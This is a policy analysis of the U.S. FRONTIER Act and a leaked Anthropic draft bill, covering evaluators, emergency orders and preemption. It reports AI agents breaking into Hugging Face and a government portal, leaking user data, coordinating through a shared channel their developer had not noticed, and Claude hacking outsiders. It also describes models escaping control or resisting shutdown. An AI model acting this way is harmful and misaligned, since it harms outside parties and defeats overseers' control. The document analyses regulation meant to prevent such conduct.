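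A model meets the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. A model could pass with a considerable risk of disaster if its benefits were great enough. The bill gives no formula for comparing, say, faster medical research with a small chance of an engineered epidemic, so a lot would depend on the methods the under secretary approved.

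An evaluator would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the evaluator would have seven days to judge whether its response is enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the evaluator would have seven days to submit a new report. The government could also demand an assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report.

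The company would still choose its evaluator, which is the arrangement Bullock criticized in Illinois. Licensing makes this less dangerous, because an evaluator that sold easy approvals would risk its business. The under secretary must revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out.

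An evaluator would risk little else, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. That protection may draw more organizations into a new and risky market, but it leaves the under secretary with most of the responsibility for making sure they evaluate honestly.

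The bill only partly fixes the weak enforcement that Bullock found in GAAIA. It lists fines for failing to retain an evaluator, give it access or answer its report, but none for answering with a plan that the evaluator considers inadequate. The under secretary's rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", so they might cover inadequate plans, though a company could dispute whether that phrase refers to developers or to evaluators. If the danger is imminent, the evaluator must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

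### The power to stop a model

The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending" but sets no minimum probability. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes largely from the state laws.

An emergency order comes in two stages. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

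A final order requires a written finding that includes the facts and reasons behind it. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary must apply them and include the results. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If an evaluator reports that a model running inside a company is about to escape its controls, and the secretary immediately issues a provisional order, the company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the company asked on day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, and the secretary would have until day 45 to issue a final order. Until then, courts could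 review the provisional order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

The company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could overturn it only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge checks whether the official had a reasoned basis and followed the law, but does not decide the technical question independently. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

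This gives the secretary a great deal of discretion. The secretary issues a provisional order and also decides whether it was justified, or appoints the hearing officer. A company could lose more than six weeks of sales to an order that later proves mistaken. But a dangerous model can cause harm in much less time than a full trial takes. The secretary also cannot repeat a provisional order on the same facts, and Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days.

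Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. A person who willfully violates one faces up to 10 years in prison. Unless the secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had asked for a process of this kind after the June export-control order. But the bar would apply only to actions based wholly or substantially on that risk. If an administration based an export order on a lesser threat to national security, the company would have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

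### Who runs it, and how the rules can change

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new under secretary, who would license evaluators, receive reports and write most of the rules. The bill creates the post in a one-sentence definition and has no section on the office's staff or general budget. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on the bill, identifies this as a practical weakness. Companies' fees would cover only the cost of registration. GAAIA had authorized $100 million a year for the agency that would have done similar work.

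Bullock's worry about GAAIA also applies here. Such a system works only if the Commerce Department takes it seriously, and he noted that Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act would give Lutnick's office more responsibility than GAAIA did, because the secretary alone would decide on emergency orders, which the under secretary could advise on but not veto.

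The under secretary could update the requirements for frameworks without new legislation and would have to review them every year. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow", but it covers the parts most likely to go out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this flexibility one of the bill's main strengths. Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law, because evaluators could change their methods as models changed.

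The rules on coverage are much less flexible. The under secretary could raise the computing and financial thresholds but could not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, yet those improvements are mostly reasons to lower the computing threshold, since they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model built with fewer than 10^26 operations.

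For ordinary violations, such as a missing report, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Each day again counts separately, so a company that broke the rules for a month could owe about $30 million. The fine for operating without a current registration is $10,000 a day. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. States would keep this role in enforcement but lose much of their power to write rules for frontier developers.

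### Which state laws would fall

The preemption section of the U.S. House of Representatives text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks, and incident reports to government. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that, despite the word "new," the sponsors' own summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the existing laws the bill would override.

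States could not set stricter rules than the federal ones on these subjects, so New York could not require more detailed frameworks and Illinois could not require tougher audits. States also could not require developers to obtain a safety certificate before release, because the section on audits covers such approvals.

The bill spares four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
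- rules for the businesses and people who use AI systems, as long as they impose no duties on developers about how to build, test or release a model;
- laws protecting minors from AI systems, including rules on age checks and content promoting self-harm;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The exception for minors removes one of Bullock's main political objections to GAAIA, but the boundaries of the preemption are still not entirely clear. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a court might apply the preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly limit them to catastrophic ones, so it might preempt a state law requiring developers to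 report medical errors by their models.

### The debate over the bill

Bullock had thought the June text offered a good federal framework but gave up too much in return. After the revision, he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a comment that Trahan's office published, though he still wanted some flaws fixed. He had been willing to accept a one-for-one trade with the state laws, and the FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than GAAIA does.

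Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the FRONTIER Act a good bill that was "actually worth going for". He argued that federal evaluation by outside bodies would quickly build the government's capacity and reduce its reliance on improvised action by the executive branch. He also argued that it would show the government how AI companies work and what they do with unreleased models.

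The bill appears to federalize a stronger version of the state laws. It keeps their published frameworks and incident reports, and adds minimum standards, licensed evaluators, larger fines and a power to stop a model. The whistleblower protections are the clearest exception. California's might survive because they do not fit neatly into any of the three preempted subjects, but the bill is unclear on this point.

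Trahan's office collected the endorsements to promote the bill, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but several included reservations. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized the June text, called the bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, wanted the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

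The bill does not delay preemption, so it would override the state rules on enactment, a year before large developers had to publish a federal framework. The duty to retain a licensed evaluator would begin a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take the work. That would be about 18 months after enactment if the licensing rules took the full 180 days and a license followed immediately, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license. ARI's president, Brad Carson, expected the evaluation market to take years. In the meantime, a company could face fewer binding duties than it had under the state laws. The sponsors could fix this without changing the rest of the bill by delaying preemption until each federal duty took effect.

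One of Carson's two deeper objections was that preemption has no end date, so a future state legislature could not act even if the federal system failed. GAAIA would have blocked far more state laws, but only for three years. Which is worse depends largely on whether Congress and the Commerce Department can keep federal rules up to date. The under secretary could revise frameworks and evaluation methods, which makes permanent preemption less harmful than it would be under a fixed statute, but could not extend the law to smaller or more efficient developers.

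He also objected that companies would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, weighing the benefits against the risks themselves even though they profit from releasing it. The bill does leave that first decision to them, since it requires no government approval before release. An evaluator could disagree, but the secretary could intervene only if the danger was imminent. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation supported the bill partly because, he said, it would build a system of audits and disclosure without micromanaging how companies develop models.

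The bill covers some other risks in little detail. For example, a company must explain in its framework how it secures its model weights, but the bill sets no security standard. Hashim, who preferred the FRONTIER Act overall, thought Anthropic's draft handled company security, escaped models and automated AI research better.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925 in the 119th Congress. Its lead sponsors are Obernolte and Trahan, joined by Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. On July 23 the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both lead sponsors sit, and to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9. Eleven other AI measures or packages may have moved faster, having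 cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The bill had not become law by early December. Congress could still pass it after the November midterm elections, because the 119th Congress sits until January 3, 2027. If both chambers have not passed it by then, it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In July, Bullock had called passing it "a pretty heavy lift". He had also said that neither of GAAIA's lead sponsors seemed to have the support of party leaders.

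## The leaked draft: duties on AI companies and their outside evaluators

Anthropic gave its draft to what Cimino called "a small number of congressional offices" that were already working on AI safety. According to Cimino, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, the company had been promoting its Advanced AI Framework for months, and federal policymakers wanted to see what it would look like as a bill. Three people who knew about the effort described it to Politico anonymously. Politico obtained the text and published it on October 16.

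Anthropic confirmed the draft and stood behind its proposals, as it had with the framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson telling Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals, and that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

The draft never mentions Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page document with no sponsor or bill number, marked privileged and confidential and last edited on September 29. A copy spread on LinkedIn on October 19, and Rijo treated its origin as unverified. But the spokesperson's confirmation and Cimino's public defense of the text leave little doubt that it came from Anthropic.

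The draft was unfinished. Its "Findings" section, where a bill usually explains why the law is necessary, was empty. It had three possible titles, one of them the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. Penalties, time limits and a budget figure were in brackets or blank, so the draft doesn't specify how much a company would pay for breaking the rules. Anthropic may simply not have chosen the numbers yet. The lack of any licensing for evaluators is harder to attribute to haste, because the drafters wrote out an evaluation system without it.

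Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law. Mowshowitz replied that people understand a draft bill as what its author is asking for, not as the author's ideal. He thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic would offer this text as a starting point as late as September.

### Which companies and models it covers

By Rijo's reading, the draft defines a frontier model as a foundation (general-purpose) model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act is ten times higher, at 10^26, so a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would count as a frontier model under the draft but not under the others.

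The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other material modification, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained such a model or started to, so the law could apply to a company before it had a finished model.

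The draft has two tiers of developers and a revenue test of $500 million. According to Rijo's summary, the main duties fall on "the biggest AI labs". The June framework had an alternative test based on research spending, which would cover a well-funded company with no product yet. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* had criticized GAAIA's revenue-only test because it would exempt such a company even if it trained frontier models. Anthropic's draft would have a similar gap if revenue were its only test for the heavier duties.

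### Safety plans and incident reports

The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days, according to Rijo. The state laws already require both. The Commerce Department would enforce these duties, although most of the draft refers only to a bracketed "Enforcement Authority".

The value of a published plan depends on who decides what goes into it. The draft would not let Commerce set a standard for what counts as a safe model, so the company would probably have a lot of freedom over what its plan says.

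Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its voluntary safety policy, shows how a company might use that freedom. Calvin called the framework weaker than the voluntary policy and said it contained nothing binding on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and summarizes Amodei's reply to Calvin, in which he defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A company may have good reasons to promise less in a document the government can enforce than in one the company can rewrite at will. But the enforceable promises are the ones that count if the company later comes under pressure to release a model.

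Incident reports have a related weakness, since the company involved writes the first account of what happened. Calvin cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Officials would have learned of the hacking from a prompt report, but they would still have needed someone independent to find out why it occurred.

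### Security, escaped models and automated research

Some of the draft's critics thought parts of it were better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim preferred its provisions on company security, "containment failure" and automated AI research. Calvin, one of the draft's angriest critics, also acknowledged that it had good provisions. Mowshowitz called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

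The FRONTIER Act sets no standard for protecting model weights. Theft matters more for AI models than for most products because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and an order to the developer cannot recover the stolen copy.

**Containment failure** is the escape of a model from its developer's control. For example, a model might copy itself to a server outside the company, or keep working after staff have tried to shut it down. Rules about releasing models do little to prevent this, because a model can escape during training or internal use, before anyone has proposed releasing it.

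**Automated AI research.** If recursive self-improvement is fast enough, a company could have a much more capable model than the one its staff or evaluators last examined.

Automated research is not one of the draft's enumerated risks, the dangers that can justify blocking a model. As Politico described them, these are the creation or release of a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, and a cyberattack. The draft addresses automated research elsewhere, but an evaluator alarmed by how quickly a company's models were improving would still have to connect that improvement to one of the three listed dangers before the draft's emergency duties applied. The June framework partly supports this choice, because it treated automated research as dangerous mainly for speeding up the other risks. But by the time an evaluator can point to a specific weapon or cyberattack, the model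 may already be far more capable.

### How the evaluators would work

The draft relies on independent evaluators to check what companies say about themselves. An evaluator would register with the Commerce Department, then assess a company's practices and models every 180 days. It could certify its own fitness for the work, according to Hashim, and would not need a license like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

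The company being evaluated may pay for the work, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to the draft text that Bot Mutiny quotes. This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report. Illinois has the same rule for its auditors.

If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell Commerce within 72 hours. This must be a foreseeable risk, from one of the three listed dangers, of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. As reported, the list includes biological weapons but not the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the state laws also cover.

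Bot Mutiny reports that the 72 hours run from the completion of the assessment. This could delay the warning of an emergency by weeks. Suppose an evaluator begins an assessment on March 1, finds on March 10 that a model can break out of its test environment and attack outside computers, and finishes on April 30. It would have until May 3 to notify Commerce, almost eight weeks after the discovery. A conscientious evaluator would presumably call Commerce on March 10, but a deadline exists for evaluators who are less conscientious, or whose client is asking them to wait until the report is ready. The drafters could fix this by starting the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good reason to believe the danger exists.

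Under the 180-day cycle, a model that became dangerous the week after an assessment might go almost six months without another outside examination, unless an incident drew attention to it. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would be better placed to notice the change.

These details also affect whether Commerce could block a model. It would have to make its own case to a federal court, and it could hardly do so without knowing what was happening inside the company. Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator picked by the company would probably be the government's only source of that information. If the evaluator missed a danger, Commerce could be left without a case.

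### Bullock's objection

Bullock thought that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim quotes him. This could happen without anyone taking a bribe or lying. Bullock had earlier worried about the same thing in the Illinois law.

Suppose two registered evaluators have both certified themselves and charge a flat fee whatever they find. One charges $5 million, spends four months on each assessment, interviews engineers and insists on testing unreleased models. The other charges $500,000 and runs a standard set of tests in two weeks. A company that only wants to comply with the law will hire the second, because it charges less, takes up less of the company's engineers' time and is less likely to find a reason to delay a release. The thorough evaluator must then do less thorough assessments or lose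 its clients.

The ban on results-based pay does not remove this incentive. The fee for one assessment cannot depend on its outcome, but the company can still hire a different evaluator for the next one. Having few potential clients strengthens the incentive. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimated that the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, whose members must retain a licensed evaluator, contains roughly five companies. If Anthropic's draft covered about as many, an evaluator that displeased one client could lose about a fifth of its possible market.

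Reputation, however, gives companies a reason to choose a strict evaluator, because one known to approve everything does little to convince customers, investors or the government that their models are safe. Anthropic had already promised to let in embedded evaluators, so it might well choose a strict one. But the law matters most for companies that would not. xAI's cursory framework under California's law suggests that at least one large developer will do only what the law requires.

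Licensing would not remove the conflict, but a lax evaluator would risk losing its license. Anthropic had warned in its June framework that companies might shop for a lenient evaluator, four months before critics accused its draft of inviting them to do so.

### Rules that Commerce could not update

According to Hashim, the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. An agency with that power could start with loose requirements and tighten them as it learned which evaluators did poor work. Without it, Commerce would have to accept any evaluator that met the statute's terms, however little work it did, until Congress changed the law. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

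This is a serious fault because AI is changing quickly. Suppose that in 2027 most evaluators test one model at a time. The incident that alarmed Amodei in September involved a swarm of AI agents working together, and a model that behaves well alone might misbehave in a swarm. Commerce could urge evaluators to test models in swarms, but it could not require those tests for a valid assessment. An evaluator that added them anyway would become slower and more expensive than its competitors.

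Hashim called the rigidity "indefensible" given Anthropic's own forecasts. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Without such a law, states could have filled the gap with stricter standards of their own. Cimino later said that Anthropic wanted states to have a role in setting standards for evaluators and would revise the draft to make this clearer.

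### Why the draft might look like this

Anthropic said publicly that the draft put the framework into legislative language for discussion. That explains the 10^25 threshold and the use of outside evaluators, which both come from the framework, but not self-certification. In June, Anthropic had suggested that the government should be able to act if an evaluator was unqualified or not independent enough. The government would find that difficult if evaluators certify themselves and no agency may define "qualified."

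Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". He quotes Mowshowitz, who wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government might be unable to enforce them against everyone. The Pentagon's blacklisting and the June export-control order gave that fear some basis, and the order came from the same department that would run the new system. An official who licenses evaluators could punish a company by, for example, rejecting every evaluator willing to work with it.

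That is a reason to limit the licensing power, though not necessarily to leave it out. Congress could require Commerce to publish its standards in advance, apply them equally to every evaluator and defend refusals in court. Those protections would make it harder to single out one company while still letting the government reject incompetent evaluators.

Anthropic's long-standing distrust of detailed rules may also have contributed. But the company's objection is that early rules tend to require the wrong things, which is a reason to give an agency the power to change the details rather than set them in a statute.

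The best practical argument for self-certification is that an organization could register and start work much sooner under Anthropic's draft than under a licensing system. There are few experienced evaluators, and a licensing office would need time to write rules and review applications. If dangerous models are a year or two away, getting mediocre evaluations in 2027 might be better than waiting until 2029 for excellent ones.

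Even so, someone eventually has to develop the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point in June about OpenAI's plan for outside testing, which depended on risk thresholds and assessment bodies that mostly did not exist yet. It concluded that policymakers would have to do much of the work of building them. Anthropic's draft would have started the evaluations without requiring any federal agency to develop standards. Congress could start them just as quickly, without leaving standards permanently unassigned, by letting evaluators certify themselves for the first year or two while Commerce wrote the standards they would later have to meet.

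## The leaked draft: when the government could block a model

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an emergency would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block the model, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a very large and imminent danger of one of three kinds.

### The test

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a test with four parts. The risk must:

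- be foreseeable;
- be imminent;
- come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack;
- involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest part to prove. If an evaluator has tested a model and written down what it can do, the company can hardly argue that nobody foresaw the danger.

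Imminence is much harder, because a model can be dangerous long before anyone is about to get hurt. Suppose a model can teach a novice to make a biological weapon. After its release, a terrorist might need many months to discover this, obtain materials and succeed. On a narrow reading, the risk becomes imminent only near the end of those months, when the government may not know that the terrorist exists. On a broader reading, the risk is imminent once the company is about to release the model, since that is the government's last chance to reliably prevent the harm.

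The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but it defines that as a risk that is "present or impending". A dangerous ability that a model already has is arguably a present risk. In his own description of the draft's purpose, which Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino didn't mention imminence. He said that Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". If the draft defined imminence in those words, most of the difficulty would disappear.

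The list of dangers leaves out some large ones. It covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, so Commerce apparently could not seek an order if a model could help someone plan a nerve gas attack on a city. The same goes for a model that stole billions of dollars through ordinary fraud, unless the theft involved a cyberattack or the model had escaped its developer's control.

The figures in the last part of the test measure how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. For example, a model with a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people would kill 100 on average, more than a model certain to kill 40. Only the first could meet the draft's threshold, and whether it did would depend on whether the judge thought a 1 percent chance was enough to count as an imminent risk.

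TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. Any numerical threshold excludes cases just below it, but harm spread over many events is a more serious gap. California law counts only harm from a "single incident", and Cimino said the draft took its threshold directly from that law. Suppose a model broke into 10,000 small businesses and cost each of them $200,000. The total would be $2 billion, but if the draft also copied the "single incident" wording, the model's developer could argue that these were 10,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

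### The same figures in California law

Cimino used the California law to defend the threshold. The figures do match, but California uses them for something quite different.

| | California SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
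| Nature of the risk | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Sources of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| What the figures trigger | The company must plan for the risk and disclose how it manages it | Commerce may ask a court to block the model |

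In California, the figures define which risks a company must cover in its published safety framework, and the company can be fined for breaking that framework. Officials don't have to show that a disaster is close. A company must write about biological weapons even if it considers its model harmless, but this is a small burden.

Blocking a model can cost a company a great deal, so it is reasonable to require stronger evidence for blocking than for disclosure. But that difference means the California law can't justify the draft's threshold. California's legislators chose the figures to decide what companies should write about, and nobody in that debate had to decide how much danger justifies taking a model off the market. The draft also made the test harder to meet by replacing "material" with "imminent" and shortening the list of dangers.

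Cimino partly accepted this criticism, saying it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible. He also pointed out that the threshold would not protect companies from liability, so a company whose model killed 30 people could still be sued. Lawsuits would compensate some of the victims' families, but Commerce could not have used the draft to prevent the deaths.

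Mowshowitz thought the complaints about high thresholds were valid, and had been just as valid before Anthropic wrote its draft. In his view, the figures had always been a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher.

Anthropic had used looser language elsewhere. In its June summary of the Advanced AI Framework, it wanted the government to be able to stop or discourage the release of any model posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". On October 15, the day before Politico published the draft, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom, who had asked a panel of experts how to strengthen California's AI safety rules. According to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Rozen, 2026), the company wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model if a review finds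 that it "poses a serious risk".

The letter's details were closer to the draft than that sentence suggests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that California's attorney general could go to court over a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. A "near-term" risk still sounds easier to prove than an "imminent" one. A danger six months away might well be near-term, but a judge would probably hesitate to call it imminent.

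### What Commerce would have to prove in court

Commerce would file its petition in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, TechSpot reports. According to Hashim, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case for why the model is dangerous, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. It could presumably still use the evaluator's findings as evidence, and Cimino described the petition as "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment".

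Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous help in 30 out of 100 attempts, and the company's expert replies that the model's instructions would fail in a real laboratory. The judge would have to decide whether the evaluator or the company's expert was right, whereas a judge reviewing a final order under the FRONTIER Act would check whether the secretary had a reasoned basis for believing the evaluator.

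Judges regularly decide technical disputes, such as those over patents and medical injuries, and they can hear experts from both sides. They also have no stake in punishing a company that has annoyed the White House. But these cases usually take months or years. The evidence in them seldom goes out of date in that time, whereas a frontier model might change several times before a normal trial ended.

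Critics complained that the draft placed too high a burden of proof on Commerce. If the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" applied, Commerce would have to show that the model probably posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was probable. Good tests might prove beyond serious doubt that a model creates a 5 percent chance of an epidemic. The harder question would be whether 5 percent is enough, and a judge who owed Commerce no deference could disagree with it about that too. The burden is high mainly because Commerce must prove all four parts of the test to a judge who considers the case anew, often with evidence that only the company has.

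The judge could refuse to issue an order even if Commerce met the test. Hashim writes that the judge must first consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Under the draft, Commerce would be the only part of the federal government that could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, TechSpot reports. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim.

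The federal bar is hard to reconcile with Cimino's statement that the new power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Possibly an export order doesn't formally suspend a model, because it only restricts who may have access. But the June order on Fable 5 restricted only foreign access, and in practice everyone lost access. If the draft allows orders like that one, it gives Anthropic little protection against the kind of federal action that had hurt it most. If it forbids them, Cimino's assurance is wrong, and the government would lose the fastest power it had used against a model. Anthropic could resolve this by specifying in the bill which existing powers survive.

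### An example: a biological weapon

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model on Monday, June 21, 2027. An evaluator finds that the model can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. The case might go like this:

- **June 1:** The evaluator completes its assessment.
- **June 4:** The evaluator reports the danger to Commerce, just within its 72 hours.
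- **June 4 to 18:** Officials study the report, consult biologists, question the company and write their own case.
- **June 18:** Commerce files its petition in Washington on a Friday afternoon.
- **June 21:** The company releases the model, unless the judge has intervened over the weekend or the company has agreed to wait.
- **July and August:** Experts for both sides testify, and the judge rules.

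Two weeks would be quick for officials who had never seen the model. They could file sooner with a weaker case, but the judge would owe them no deference, so a rushed petition might fail.

On the merits, Commerce would have a strong case on three of the four parts of the test. The danger is foreseeable because the evaluator documented it. It comes from a biological weapon, and an infectious virus could easily kill more than 50 people. The company would concentrate on the fourth part, imminence. It could point out that no known terrorist had shown interest in the model, that making a virus takes skill and equipment as well as instructions, and that it was already improving its safeguards. It might win on the narrow reading of "imminent".

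The company would also tell the judge what an order would cost. If it expected to earn $10 million a day from the model, a four-month order would cost it about $1.2 billion, which is more than the draft's threshold for catastrophic damage. It could also say that doctors and scientists were waiting for the model. The judge would then have to weigh losses that are easy to calculate against Commerce's warning of an epidemic that might never occur.

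How much a delay matters depends on how the company releases the model. If people use it on the company's own servers, a judge can still cut off access in August, though some users may have saved instructions from it by then. If the company publishes the weights, the government has to act before June 21, because copies will be all over the world by August and an order then will do almost nothing.

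A temporary restraining order, a short court order that keeps things as they are until a proper hearing, would be the obvious solution. Federal judges can generally issue one in urgent cases. But the company might argue that Commerce first had to satisfy the draft's entire test, which would defeat the purpose of an urgent order. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order without going to court, possibly as early as June 4.

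### An example: the Hugging Face break-in

A real case from the summer of 2026 would have been harder for Commerce. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 agents. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a nonpublic Australian government health portal.

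Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. The company discovered this only after the break-in.

The incident fits two of the dangers on the draft's list, a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But Amodei considered the damage small, and nothing suggests that it came anywhere near $1 billion or that anyone died.

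Commerce could have replied that the law is about risk, and that agents able to break into one company might do far more damage at another. But it would have had to show that these agents posed an imminent risk of a billion-dollar attack. Amodei's warning about far greater damage would not have helped much, because he was describing a more capable swarm 6 to 12 months later. OpenAI's lawyers could have quoted him to argue that the danger was not imminent.

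Timing would also have been a problem for Commerce. Before the break-in, officials had no reason to file a petition, because even OpenAI had not noticed what its models were doing. Afterward, OpenAI could have told the judge that it had stopped the agents and closed the gaps. Commerce would then have had to show that the fixes were inadequate, which it could not have done without someone inside the company.

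So the draft probably would not have let the government halt OpenAI's models, even just after they had attacked another company. There is a case for this result, because stopping all work on a model over an incident that did little damage would be a severe response, and the government had other options. In an August letter to the AI companies, which Mowshowitz reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders called the attack "a clear violation of federal law". Prosecutors and Hugging Face's lawyers could already pursue OpenAI under existing law.

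But the break-in was also the kind of warning that a safety regulator should be able to act on, just as aviation investigators act on near-crashes. Mowshowitz argues that opponents of lower thresholds used to describe nightmare scenarios of what such rules might cover, and that real cases like Hugging Face have shifted the balance of power in that debate.

Part of the problem is that the draft ties a high threshold to a drastic remedy. A court could reasonably require much less proof before ordering something smaller, such as a pause in the models' internal use until an evaluator confirmed that the company could monitor them. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic backed narrower measures, including switching off a single agent or cutting off one customer. Those were alternatives to a "kill switch" for whole models, but the same idea would work here. A lower threshold for limited orders and a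 higher one for a complete block would have given Commerce a way to act in the Hugging Face case.

### Calvin's objection

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft requires the court to consider the harm an order would do, but not the harm of refusing one, such as harm to the public if the model stays available.

A defender of the draft could answer that by the time the judge weighs the burdens of an order, Commerce must already have proved an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Judges also normally consider both sides before they issue an injunction, and a sensible judge would be unlikely to ignore a possible epidemic just because the statute didn't mention it.

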